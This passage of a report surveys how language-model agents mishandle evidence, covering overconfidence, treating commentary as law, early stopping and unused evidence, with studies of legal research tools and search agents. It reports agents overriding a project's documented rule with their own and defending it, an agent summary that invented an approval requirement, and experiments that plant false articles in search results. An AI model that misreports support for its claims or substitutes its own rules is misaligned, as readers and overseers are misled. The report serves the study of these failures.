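# How language-model agents misjudge evidence: inference stated as fact, false consensus and unwarranted certainty

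## What these failures are and how they differ from hallucination

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a search engine, a file store or a program that runs code. It takes several steps before it answers, and each step builds on the results of earlier ones. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. The *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's steps.

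Much of the concern about language-model agents has centred on *hallucination*, which in its narrow sense means content the model made up, such as a court case that never took place. But an agent that cites only real documents and quotes them correctly can still mislead its reader about what is known. It may guess at a point the documents leave open, or pass over the one document that settles the matter. These are failures of *support*, the relation between a claim and evidence that would justify a careful reader in accepting it.

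### How an agent arrives at an answer

An agent answering a question turns it into search queries, gets back a list of titles with short extracts, reads some of the pages, takes notes and combines them into an answer. The text gets shorter at almost every step. Words such as "probably" or "according to the seller" look like padding and are easily lost.

The loss can begin with the search results. An extract is only a sentence or two from a page, so the agent won't see the date at the top or the exception in the next paragraph unless it opens the page.

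In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries stated findings more broadly than the originals, for example by turning a result about a trial's participants into a claim about patients in general, or a description into advice. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26 to 73% of cases, and Claude models did it least. Prompts that asked for accuracy increased the problem. On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's rate rose from 45% with a simple request to 60% with a request for accuracy. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The measure is also strict, since it counts even a change from past to present tense.

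Note-taking matters because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent nears the limit, many harnesses have it write a summary, drop most of the earlier history and continue from the summary. This is called *compaction*. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's summary turned a rejection into a standing requirement for approval that was not in the record. The agent that took over asked for confirmation in all four runs, but in none after the researchers changed the summary's wording to state that no approval was necessary.

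Doubt disappears in the same way. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), 62.5% of the summaries presented an unresolved ambiguity as settled. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gives the example of an agent that hears "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory system stores a dated statement that Alice is now an administrator, and a later step grants her access she never had. In the stored memories Kwon examined, this loss of doubt accounted for 55% of the bad entries drawn from conversational hearsay but only 7% of those from business email.

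Models that shorten a claim are more likely to keep its doubt if the doubt has its own labelled field. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had two models compress the same claims, once with the doubt in brackets and once with it in a labelled field. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 14% of cases with brackets and 30% with the field; Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 41% and 56%, respectively. The models had to fit eight notes into 25 words or fewer, so the difference between formats is more informative than the rates themselves. Kwon compares the labelled field to the grammar of languages that, unlike English, require speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else.

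Newer models rarely write down plain factual errors, but the ones they do write down often persist. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents built on gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-6-astra left notes for their successors about the rules of simulated worlds. Late notes misstated 6% and 4% of the facts, respectively. When a note misstated a fact, the next note misstated it again in 60% and 49% of cases and corrected it in only 16% and 20%.

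An agent can go wrong when it combines its notes, even if its search found everything it needed (*Beyond Fluency*, 2026). *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed attempts by agents built on twelve models. In 25 of those attempts, the agent replaced the project's documented rule with its own and then defended it. Groups of agents have a further problem, since one may hold evidence that another needs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,430 trajectories in which agents failed in some way to use tools or evidence properly. In 300 of these, the agents ignored or did not share a relevant result that was available, while they misread a result in only 14.

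How a note is worded also affects what the agent does next. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, on decisions that depended on a stored memory. The models acted on an unhedged statement almost regardless of the source it named, and mostly discounted a hedged one. This can do harm even without deception, if a remark was once true but no longer is and the agent never saw a correction.

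The reader of an agent's report may have no way to tell how well supported its claims are. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* that models express recall, inference and guesswork with the same fluency, though the paper presents parts of this account as hypothesis. The problem is no smaller when the reader is another program. Vinay (2025) warns in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that later components treat confident wording as certainty and skip verification.

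### Truth and support

A claim can be true or false whether or not it has good support. Suppose someone asks an agent when the town library closes on Friday.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The agent reads 6 p.m. in the library's current timetable and reports it. The library closes at 6. | The agent finds no timetable, assumes the same hours as in the next town, and reports 6 p.m. The library does close at 6. |
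| **False** | The agent reads 6 p.m. in the current timetable and reports it. A burst pipe has shut the library at noon, and nobody has posted a notice. | The agent finds no timetable, assumes the same hours as in the next town, and reports 8 p.m. The library closes at 6. |

A check for invented content tests whether the documents, quotations and figures behind an answer exist. It would catch an agent that made up a timetable, but it would miss both unsupported answers in the table, because the next town's hours are real. It would also pass the answer that the burst pipe made false, though a careful reader would have made the same mistake in that case.

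Checking the answer against the facts works better on false claims, but it still passes a lucky guess. An agent that guessed the right closing time today will guess wrong elsewhere, and a reader who sees only "6 p.m." cannot tell whether the agent guessed it or looked it up.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) uses the term *epistemic honesty* for claims that are proportionate to their justification. By this definition, a model can be epistemically dishonest even if it is usually right, and an honest model will sometimes be wrong.

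### Five failures, and a garden shed

The failures are easiest to see side by side in one case. The following example is invented. A homeowner asks an agent whether a garden shed needs a permit. The shed is 8 feet high, with a floor of 110 square feet and an open porch of another 15. The agent's search brings up five documents:

- the city ordinance, which requires a permit for any outbuilding larger than 120 square feet or higher than 10 feet;
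- a city leaflet, which explains that sheds up to 120 square feet need no permit;
- two blogs that copy the leaflet;
- a recent amendment to the ordinance, which lowers the limit to 100 square feet but spares sheds that their owners ordered before July.

The ordinance and the amendment are *primary sources*, the texts that set the rule. The leaflet and the blogs are *secondary sources*, which explain the rule but have no authority of their own. A sound answer would be that the shed needs a permit if the homeowner ordered it in July or later, and that the leaflet is out of date. If the homeowner ordered it earlier, the old limit of 120 square feet still applies, and the need for a permit depends on whether the porch counts towards that limit, which is a question for the city.

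*Inference presented as fact* occurs when an agent draws a conclusion and writes it as if it were stated in the evidence. The ordinance has no rule for measuring a shed with a porch. The agent infers that only the enclosed floor counts and writes, "The city does not count porches." The inference may be correct, but the homeowner has no way of knowing that the agent inferred it.

An agent makes the error of *a secondary source treated as a rule* when it gives an explanation of a rule the same authority as the rule itself. For example, an agent might rely on a leaflet and state that "City law exempts sheds up to 120 square feet." The leaflet omits the ordinance's height limit, so the claim would mislead a homeowner with a tall shed even under the old law.

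*Conflicting sources merged* means that the agent combines accounts that disagree into one that hides the disagreement. For example, it might write that the limit is "between 100 and 120 square feet, depending on the shed", even though no document contains such a range.

*Decisive evidence omitted* means that the agent leaves out evidence that would change the answer or how confident it should be. "The ordinance sets the limit at 120 square feet, so a shed of 110 needs no permit" is based on a correct quotation from a real document, but it omits the amendment. The agent may never have opened the amendment, or may have read it but dropped it between taking notes and writing the answer. Whether an answer is supported therefore depends on the evidence available to the agent as well as on the page it cites.

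The last failure is *certainty beyond the evidence*, in which the agent expresses more certainty than its evidence supports. "You definitely need a permit" may well be true, but the agent can't be certain because the homeowner has not said when they ordered the shed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) insist in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and that an evaluator should not treat them as the same.

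A common cause of excessive certainty is *false consensus*, in which an agent mistakes agreement among sources for independent confirmation. The agent counts the ordinance, the leaflet and the two blogs, and writes that four sources confirm the shed needs no permit. But the blogs copied the leaflet and the leaflet restates the old ordinance, so the four pages amount to one piece of evidence.

The categories overlap. The answer with four sources also omits the amendment, so a careful grader would mark it for both failures. None of these answers contains an invented document, so they would all pass a check that looks only for invention.

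### Measuring certainty

A single answer rarely shows whether an agent is overconfident, but a large set of answers can be used to measure its *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, and 70 are right. A calibrated agent would have got 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points. It could correct this without learning anything new by giving the same answers at 70% confidence.

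When an agent uses several levels of confidence, evaluators make the same comparison at each level. A common summary figure, the *expected calibration error*, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each level. If the agent gave another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 were right, its error over all 200 would be 10 points.

An agent can be well calibrated even if none of its answers rest on evidence. For example, an agent that settled every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and always stated 50% confidence, would be well calibrated over time because about half its answers would be right.

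Şenol and colleagues measured calibration together with restraint, the willingness to hedge or decline. They tested language models without search on 3,000 questions about things a model could not know or was unlikely to know, such as invented entities, events after its training and figures missing from a supplied document. The 14 models in the main analysis scored between 0.31 and 0.81 on the combined measure, although nearly all could extract a fact that a document did contain. Models that hedged or declined more often were not reliably better calibrated, but 14 models are too few to settle whether the two are related. Part of the overconfidence may come from how developers test models, since common scoring gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer and so rewards guessing.

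### The dispute over the word

The word *hallucination* comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. Some critics reject its use for language models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts their argument that a model is indifferent to truth and so does not misperceive anything. Most researchers keep the word but disagree about how much it covers.

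Part of the disagreement is historical. According to Liu and colleagues, early researchers on automatic summaries used "hallucination" for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Many later authors used it for false statements. The two meanings can conflict. For example, a model might be given a text in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asked for his address. If it answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the answer is true but contradicts the source.

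Some current definitions of hallucination are very broad. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) includes any unhedged statement that an expert judges to be unverified. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), on descriptions of images, includes answers more specific than the picture allows: a model may infer Paris from the Eiffel Tower, but not Thailand from a generic tropical beach. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also includes leaving out crucial details from a source. For legal agents, *LexAgentHallu* (2026) adds settling on a conclusion too early and quoting out of context. *"Tiny" Silent Hallucinations in Agentic AI* goes further, including false assumptions that affect an agent's actions but are never shown to the user.

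Other authors define hallucination more narrowly, closer to invention. *AgentRx* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing failed trajectories, has one category for information with no basis in any input and another for tool results that the agent misread or used only in part. Kwon writes of the case of Alice's promotion that "Nothing was hallucinated", because the claim was kept and only its status as hearsay was lost. Liu and colleagues would reserve the term for claims that are false according to a stated reference, which excludes claims that nobody can check.

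Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose defining hallucination as confident error in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, so a model that admits its doubt does not hallucinate. They found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

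The broad usage of "hallucination" is useful because it requires evaluators to check whether a claim has support, so a lucky guess does not pass. Its disadvantage is that it produces a single error rate for failures that need different remedies. Better search may help an agent that lacks a fact, but it will not restore the word "reportedly" after the agent has deleted it from its own notes.

The narrow use of "hallucination" separates invention from other errors and makes it easier to count, but readers may mistake a low count for general reliability. *AGORA* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions from workplace archives, uses the term only for fabricated answers and forgotten findings. Hallucination in that sense stayed below 12% across the frontier models. For nearly all the models tested, most errors came from skipping a required document, taking the wrong value from the right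 one, or ignoring a stated requirement of the question.

All five failures can occur without the model making anything up, so the narrow sense of *hallucination* is more useful for studying them. From here on, the word means content the model made up. Where a study uses a broader definition, this report gives that definition with the study's figures.

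## Legal research tools that take commentary for law

In the garden shed example, one agent repeated a city leaflet correctly but misstated the law, because it presented the leaflet's content as city law. Legal research is a good place to study this failure because lawyers rank their sources by formal rules, so a reader can often tell exactly which text should have decided a question and whether a tool used it.

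### How lawyers rank their sources

In the United States, the ranking runs roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Source | What it is | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The founding law of the country or of a state | Prevails over the statutes and regulations beneath it |
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | Binds everyone it covers, unless it conflicts with the constitution |
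| Regulation | A rule that an agency makes under powers a statute gives it | Binds, as long as it stays within those powers |
| Binding precedent | A ruling by a court that has authority over the one deciding the case | Settles what the texts above mean |
| Agency guidance | An agency's explanation of the rules, such as a leaflet or a page of frequently asked questions | Usually does not bind courts |
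| Commentary | Textbooks, practice notes, articles and blogs | Binds nobody, though a good textbook may persuade a judge |

The order in the table is not rigid. A court can strike down a statute that breaches the constitution, and a legislature can rewrite a statute after a court has interpreted it. Precedent binds in only one direction. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives the example of the UK Supreme Court, whose rulings can bind the High Court but which is not bound by High Court rulings. Even the Supreme Court's rulings lose their force if a court with the power to overrule them does so. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, add that a court must normally apply the version of a law in force when the events took place.

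The parts of a single judgment also differ in authority. Only the rule on which the decision rests binds later courts. The judge's passing remarks do not, and neither do the parties' arguments, which a court may repeat at length before rejecting. Judges do not label these parts, so readers have to tell them apart themselves.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction in international law between treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and UN committees' comments interpreting those treaties. The comments carry authority but are not legally binding.

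An accurate summary of a leaflet can therefore misstate the law, because the ordinance overrides the leaflet wherever the two disagree. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example in which a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One paragraph of the appeal rules sets a 30-day limit, but the next allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A leaflet could fairly summarize the rules as "Civil appeals are due within 30 days", but a user who relied on that summary on day 40 would give up a right to appeal that they still had.

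Commentary is still useful. Lawyers often begin with a textbook to find out which statutes and cases to read. An agent can do the same, provided it then reads them or tells the user that it has not.

### The Stanford study

In 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT made up. Legal database publishers were by then promoting research tools that used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the results. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

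In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools between March and May 2024. They assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 concerned rules that vary by place or had changed over time, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of a judgment.

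Magesh and colleagues graded the answers by hand. They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement. They called a correct answer *misgrounded* if it cited a source that did not support it or did not apply, such as one from the wrong jurisdiction. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no citations. To check the grading, another person scored 48 answers without seeing the first grades and gave 85% of them the same grade. The researchers use "hallucination" for both incorrect and misgrounded answers, so their figures include many answers in which the tool invented nothing.

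| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False or misgrounded | Share of false or misgrounded answers involving inapplicable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 38% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% |

All three tools gave false or misgrounded answers less often than GPT-4 without search. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to include an error. Ask Practical Law AI searched only commentary articles by its publisher's own lawyers, with no direct access to statutes or judgments, and so left most of the questions without a complete answer.

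The table's last column, *inapplicable authority*, is closest to the failure at issue here. It covers errors in which the tool relied on a source from the wrong jurisdiction or court, on the wrong statute, or on an overruled case. Lexis+ AI, for instance, answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. Multiplying the last two columns suggests that this kind of error affected about 6 to 8% of each tool's answers. The researchers inferred the causes from the documents each tool displayed, since they could not see exactly what text had reached the model.

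Other errors came from mistaking a party's statements for the court's rulings. A party's statements are not law, even when a real judgment repeats them. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited was the court's description of an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. The same tool reported that a federal appeals court had recognised a section of the US Code as unconstitutional, when the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected the argument.

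The tools also confused the ranks of courts. According to one Westlaw answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska court had not mentioned the case.

The tools sometimes ranked legal sources correctly. One question assumed an old reading of the time limit for certain claims under the False Claims Act. The US Supreme Court had found the time limit ambiguous, and Congress had later clarified it. Lexis+ AI pointed out the mistake and cited the amended statute.

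### One wrong answer, step by step

Before finalizing their questions, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI which standard of review (how strictly a court examines a law) applies to abortion regulations under the US Constitution. Lexis+ AI cited a real source for a wrong statement of law. Its answer is the clearest example of this error, though the figures above don't include it.

1. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the US Supreme Court set the "undue burden" test. A regulation failed the test if it put a substantial obstacle in the way of a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus was viable.
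2. In another case, *Planned Parenthood of the Heartland v. Reynolds*, a court described the test from *Casey*.
3. In 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The correct standard became rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to satisfy.
4. Lexis+ AI found *Reynolds* and answered that the undue burden test is "currently" the governing standard, citing *Reynolds*.
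5. Beside the citation, Lexis displayed a favourable symbol from its service for tracking how later courts have treated a case. No court had overturned *Reynolds*.

Most checks would miss the error in this answer, because *Reynolds* exists, had not been overturned, and does describe the test. A judgment is a primary source only for what its own court decided, so *Reynolds* is a secondary source on the rule in *Casey*, and its description was out of date. To catch the error, the tool would have had to look up *Casey* and check whether it had been overturned.

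Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake, although its sources were right about the law. It cited three articles in support of the undue burden test, but all three discuss the reversal of *Casey* and of *Roe v. Wade*, the earlier ruling that had established a right to abortion. One mentions the overturning of *Roe* in its title.

Symbols that show whether a case is still good law can also make an error harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software left out citations to cases with a red warning flag but kept text drawn from them. If so, it removed citations from the claims that most needed checking.

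### Newer tools

The 2024 figures describe products that their makers have since replaced or changed. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and the researchers noticed answers changing while they worked. They also deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. Neither 17% nor 33% can be taken as the error rate of a legal tool on sale today.

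The types of error depend less on the particular product. Search software usually retrieves text that resembles the question, and an overruled case can resemble it as closely as the case that replaced it. Better models may have learned to tell the two apart, but new tests are needed to find out.

Some of these tests come from the vendors. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks. Thomson Reuters made both CoCounsel Legal and the benchmark, so the evaluation cannot replace an independent one. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *There's No Free Benchmark* that legal benchmarks can be captured or watered down.

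The most useful outside test since the Stanford study is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. In July 2025, the company put 200 questions about US law to three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist tools.

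Vals AI also graded the choice of authority, which made up 40% of the total score. Answers earned full marks if they cited the sources in a reference answer, and lost a mark if their sources were valid but weaker. Weaker sources included a lower court's ruling where a higher court had decided the matter, a draft bill, and a law that had since changed. The specialist tools scored an average of 6 points more than ChatGPT on this criterion.

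One question required a survey of the law in all 50 states. Alexi did not look for the primary law of every state and gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. Counsel Stack ran out of time. ChatGPT and the lawyers also relied on a handful of public sources rather than authoritative ones, but their answers were correct and complete.

Another Vals AI example asked how many states require a uniform application form for hospital financial aid. ChatGPT correctly identified two states with such laws in force but cited only an article on the subject. The specialist tools missed at least one state or found no such laws. None of them found Colorado, where the requirement had just expired. A grader who looked only at the answers would have preferred ChatGPT's, even though a lawyer could not have cited its source to a court as law.

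The questions told the tools which body of law to search, which probably made choosing sources easier than it is in practice. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participating vendor is its customer. The study did not retest the products that Stanford tested. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. A third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication.

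### Scoring the choice of authority

The only direct evidence that tools take commentary for law is a few documented cases. The Stanford study counted wrong and misgrounded answers, and its category of inapplicable authority combines authority from the wrong jurisdiction with overruled cases. The Vals score for authority also falls when a citation is missing or irrelevant. Neither study reports how often a tool presented an explanation of a rule as the rule.

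Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluators should check every claim that could change what a user does, and its source. The source must exist, support the claim, apply to the case, be current, and have the legal status the answer gives it. An answer fails the last requirement if, for example, it presents a dissent or a secondary source as controlling law. To check this, a grader would compare the legal force the answer claims for a source with the force it has in that jurisdiction.

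They predict that this check will expose many errors that existing scores miss, but they have not yet measured any model. For their pilot, they hand-wrote 18 answers to six difficult questions. The pilot shows that a grader can judge a source's status separately from its existence and topic, but it does not show how often real tools confuse them. Some of the answers made no definite claims, which avoided unsupported statements but left out information that the law did support, so caution alone does not solve the problem.

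Other recent benchmarks cover parts of the problem. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tests which cases models can cite from memory, without search, so it cannot show how a tool chooses between a statute and an article about it. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests how well models classify later cases' treatment of an earlier one, the skill Lexis+ AI needed for *Casey*. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores the citations in long research reports on Chinese law, using 72 tasks that each require both cases and statutes.

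Legal Research Bench, another test by Vals AI, is closer to an agent's real work. As *Thomson* (2026) describes it, an agent has up to three hours to research a question with case-law search, web search and other tools. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the authoritative sources for each. Some questions are labelled as involving conflicting authorities or depending on which law was valid at the time. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement on its list, about nine on average, because a legal answer can read well and still omit the critical point. Readers therefore cannot tell from a failure whether the agent chose the wrong authority or missed something else, unless the evaluator also reports the result for each requirement.

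Developers can also build the ranking into the tool. *LawCompass* (2026) sorts statutes and cases by authority and instructs its model to present and cite the stronger ones first. It can do this only where its database records a source's rank. The instruction concerns the order of the sources, so the model could still overstate what a weaker one establishes.

### Better and worse sources outside law

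Most questions have no official ranking of sources, but some sources still deserve more trust than others. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), where SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy, measured whether models act on such differences. The evidence is indirect here because the test concerns the reliability of sources, not their authority. A model could pass it and still present the city's leaflet on sheds as law, since the leaflet is a fairly reliable source.

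The researchers generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the answers could not be in any model's training data. Some documents imitated *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* or Wikipedia. Others imitated Reddit or 4chan posts, fan fiction, or rambling texts with no named author. The researchers labelled each document with a web address or other sign of its source, and instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

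In the first task, the model was asked a question when the only relevant document was untrustworthy, so the right response was to decline to answer. GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B had error rates above 90% for every type of source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but still had error rates of 37% with 4chan and 71% with fan fiction.

The models did much better in the second task, which added a good source that contradicted the bad one. The error rates of o3 and o4-mini were 8% or lower in all but one pairing of sources, while GPT-4o's ranged from 10% to 34%. The models could evidently tell the sources apart, but many used a bad source when they had nothing better. An agent that finds a leaflet but no statute is in a similar position.

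Real news articles were harder, perhaps because reliable and unreliable ones are similar in style. The researchers inserted contradictory details into pairs of articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters version in 24% of cases, mostly by answering "I don't know". When the researchers asked it to explain one such answer, about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, it correctly rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy, but it had not used that rating to choose its answer.

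In the third task, the models wrote a factual summary from one good and one bad source, and another model checked whether the summary used anything from the bad one. Material from Reddit influenced more than half of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini in every pairing of sources. With fan fiction, the rate was between 7 and 25% for Gemini and between 49 and 56% for o3.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks involved at most two relevant sources, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The way the errors arose is still informative. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source and should be used only if another source confirmed its content. No other source did, but the model's first draft mentioned that the fictional agency might run grants for local projects. The final summary gave the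 programme's name, which appeared only in the fan fiction.

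## Search agents that stop before the decisive page

In the garden shed example, an agent that stopped after reading the ordinance and the leaflet would miss the amendment. The two documents agree on the size limit, so nothing in them would suggest that a page was missing.

A search agent decides after every step whether to search again, open another page or answer. In a typical harness, the search ends when the model writes a reply without calling a tool. The model therefore judges whether it has enough evidence without knowing what the unread pages contain. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write user documentation, cites two earlier studies of this decision. In SeekBench, search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. CaRT showed that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking whether they have found the fact that settles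 the question.

### The Synthetic Web experiment

Early stopping is hard to study on the real web, where nobody knows every relevant page and a model may remember the answer from its training. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) avoids both problems with an artificial internet. GPT-5 invented four worlds, each with its own laws, companies and events, and wrote 15,476 articles about them for 77 websites of varying reliability. The researchers recorded the true facts so they could grade every answer. They dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587.

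The agents had two tools. One returned ten search results, each with a title, a short extract and the site's name, and the other opened an article in full. The agents could use the tools for up to 100 rounds. The researchers warned them that some sources were unreliable and advised them to compare several. Each model attempted every question ten times with ordinary search results, then ten more times with one plausible but false article added at the top of the first list of results. All the true articles stayed available.

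| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results | Accuracy with the false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models could answer hardly any questions even with ordinary search results, so their scores can't be used to measure the effect of the false article. The other four models' scores fell by between 23 and 47 percentage points.

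The models did not search noticeably more when the false article contradicted the rest of the evidence. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article, far below the limit. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell, so a user who saw only the answer and its confidence would have had no warning that the answer might be wrong. Expected calibration error rose for all four models that could do the task.

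People did much better with the same tools. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, they answered 98% correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The sample is small, and seeing each question in both conditions may have helped them. Still, their scores show that the available articles contained enough evidence to reject the false one. The newest of the six models dates from August 2025, so current agents may score differently.

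### Evidence not found and evidence not used

One question was about the maximum penalty for running an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets under a fictional law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million per violation, while the false article gave $8.7 million.

GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence, although the next articles in the list had the correct figure. In some runs, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

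GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave the same answer, but GPT-4o failed to find the evidence, while GPT-5 found it and did not use it. This difference is visible only in their trajectories. A longer search might have corrected GPT-4o's answer, but GPT-5 had already read the correct figure. Agents also leave evidence unused when they notice a conflict and do not report it, or run an experiment and ignore the result.

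Shah and Ozgur describe both kinds of failure but do not count how many wrong answers came from each. Many failures followed only one or two tool calls. At the other extreme, GPT-5 made 162 calls and still put a series of regulatory events in the wrong order.

*DRNOISE* (2026) comes closer to separating the two failures. Each of its 100 questions requires an agent to combine several records. One asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the answer, but no single record states it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking summary that stated a wrong answer.

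With the summary, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had answered more than 80% of the questions correctly without it: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, MiMo v2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.4 also made 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records at the start, along with the false summary, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. It could evidently use the evidence in most cases once it had all of it. But supplying everything at once also changes the task, so this result does not show what share of the errors came from stopping early. In one of three trajectories the researchers examined closely, the agent stopped before it had enough evidence. In the other two, it gave the false answer even though its searches had returned records that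 refuted that answer.

*DRNOISE* expresses the distinction in a formula, given here with simpler symbols:

*d* = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

Here *d* is the probability that the agent gives the false answer, and *r* is the probability that it finds evidence refuting that answer before it stops searching. The agent gives the false answer with probability *a* if it has not found such evidence and with probability *b* if it has. Better searching raises *r*, and better use of evidence lowers *b*.

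By this formula, early stopping alone can make an agent wrong most of the time. Suppose an agent needs five searches to assemble a refutation and has a 20% chance of stopping before each one. It will complete all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If it gives the false answer whenever it stops short, it will be wrong 67% of the time, even if it never misuses a refutation it has found. Raising the limit on the number of searches would not help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit.

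Newer models differ in where they fail. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents search small collections of very short fictional documents. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, largely by changing what it searched for. The suggested name appeared in 68% of its queries, up from 15%. The share of runs in which it found a document supporting the correct answer fell from 75.5% to 34.5%. When it opened such a document, it never gave the suggested answer.

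GLM-5 opened documents supporting the correct answer about as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 21 points. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss.

### False conclusions in research reports

Deep research systems run many searches and write a long report, so they have more opportunities to catch a false claim. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often false claims still reach the report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a conclusion they had confirmed was false and added documents supporting it to the pages the system could retrieve.

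Their measure, the *false-conclusion adoption rate*, is the percentage of finished reports that endorse the false conclusion. A report that only mentions, quotes or refutes it does not count. The researchers used a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, which agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 sampled reports.

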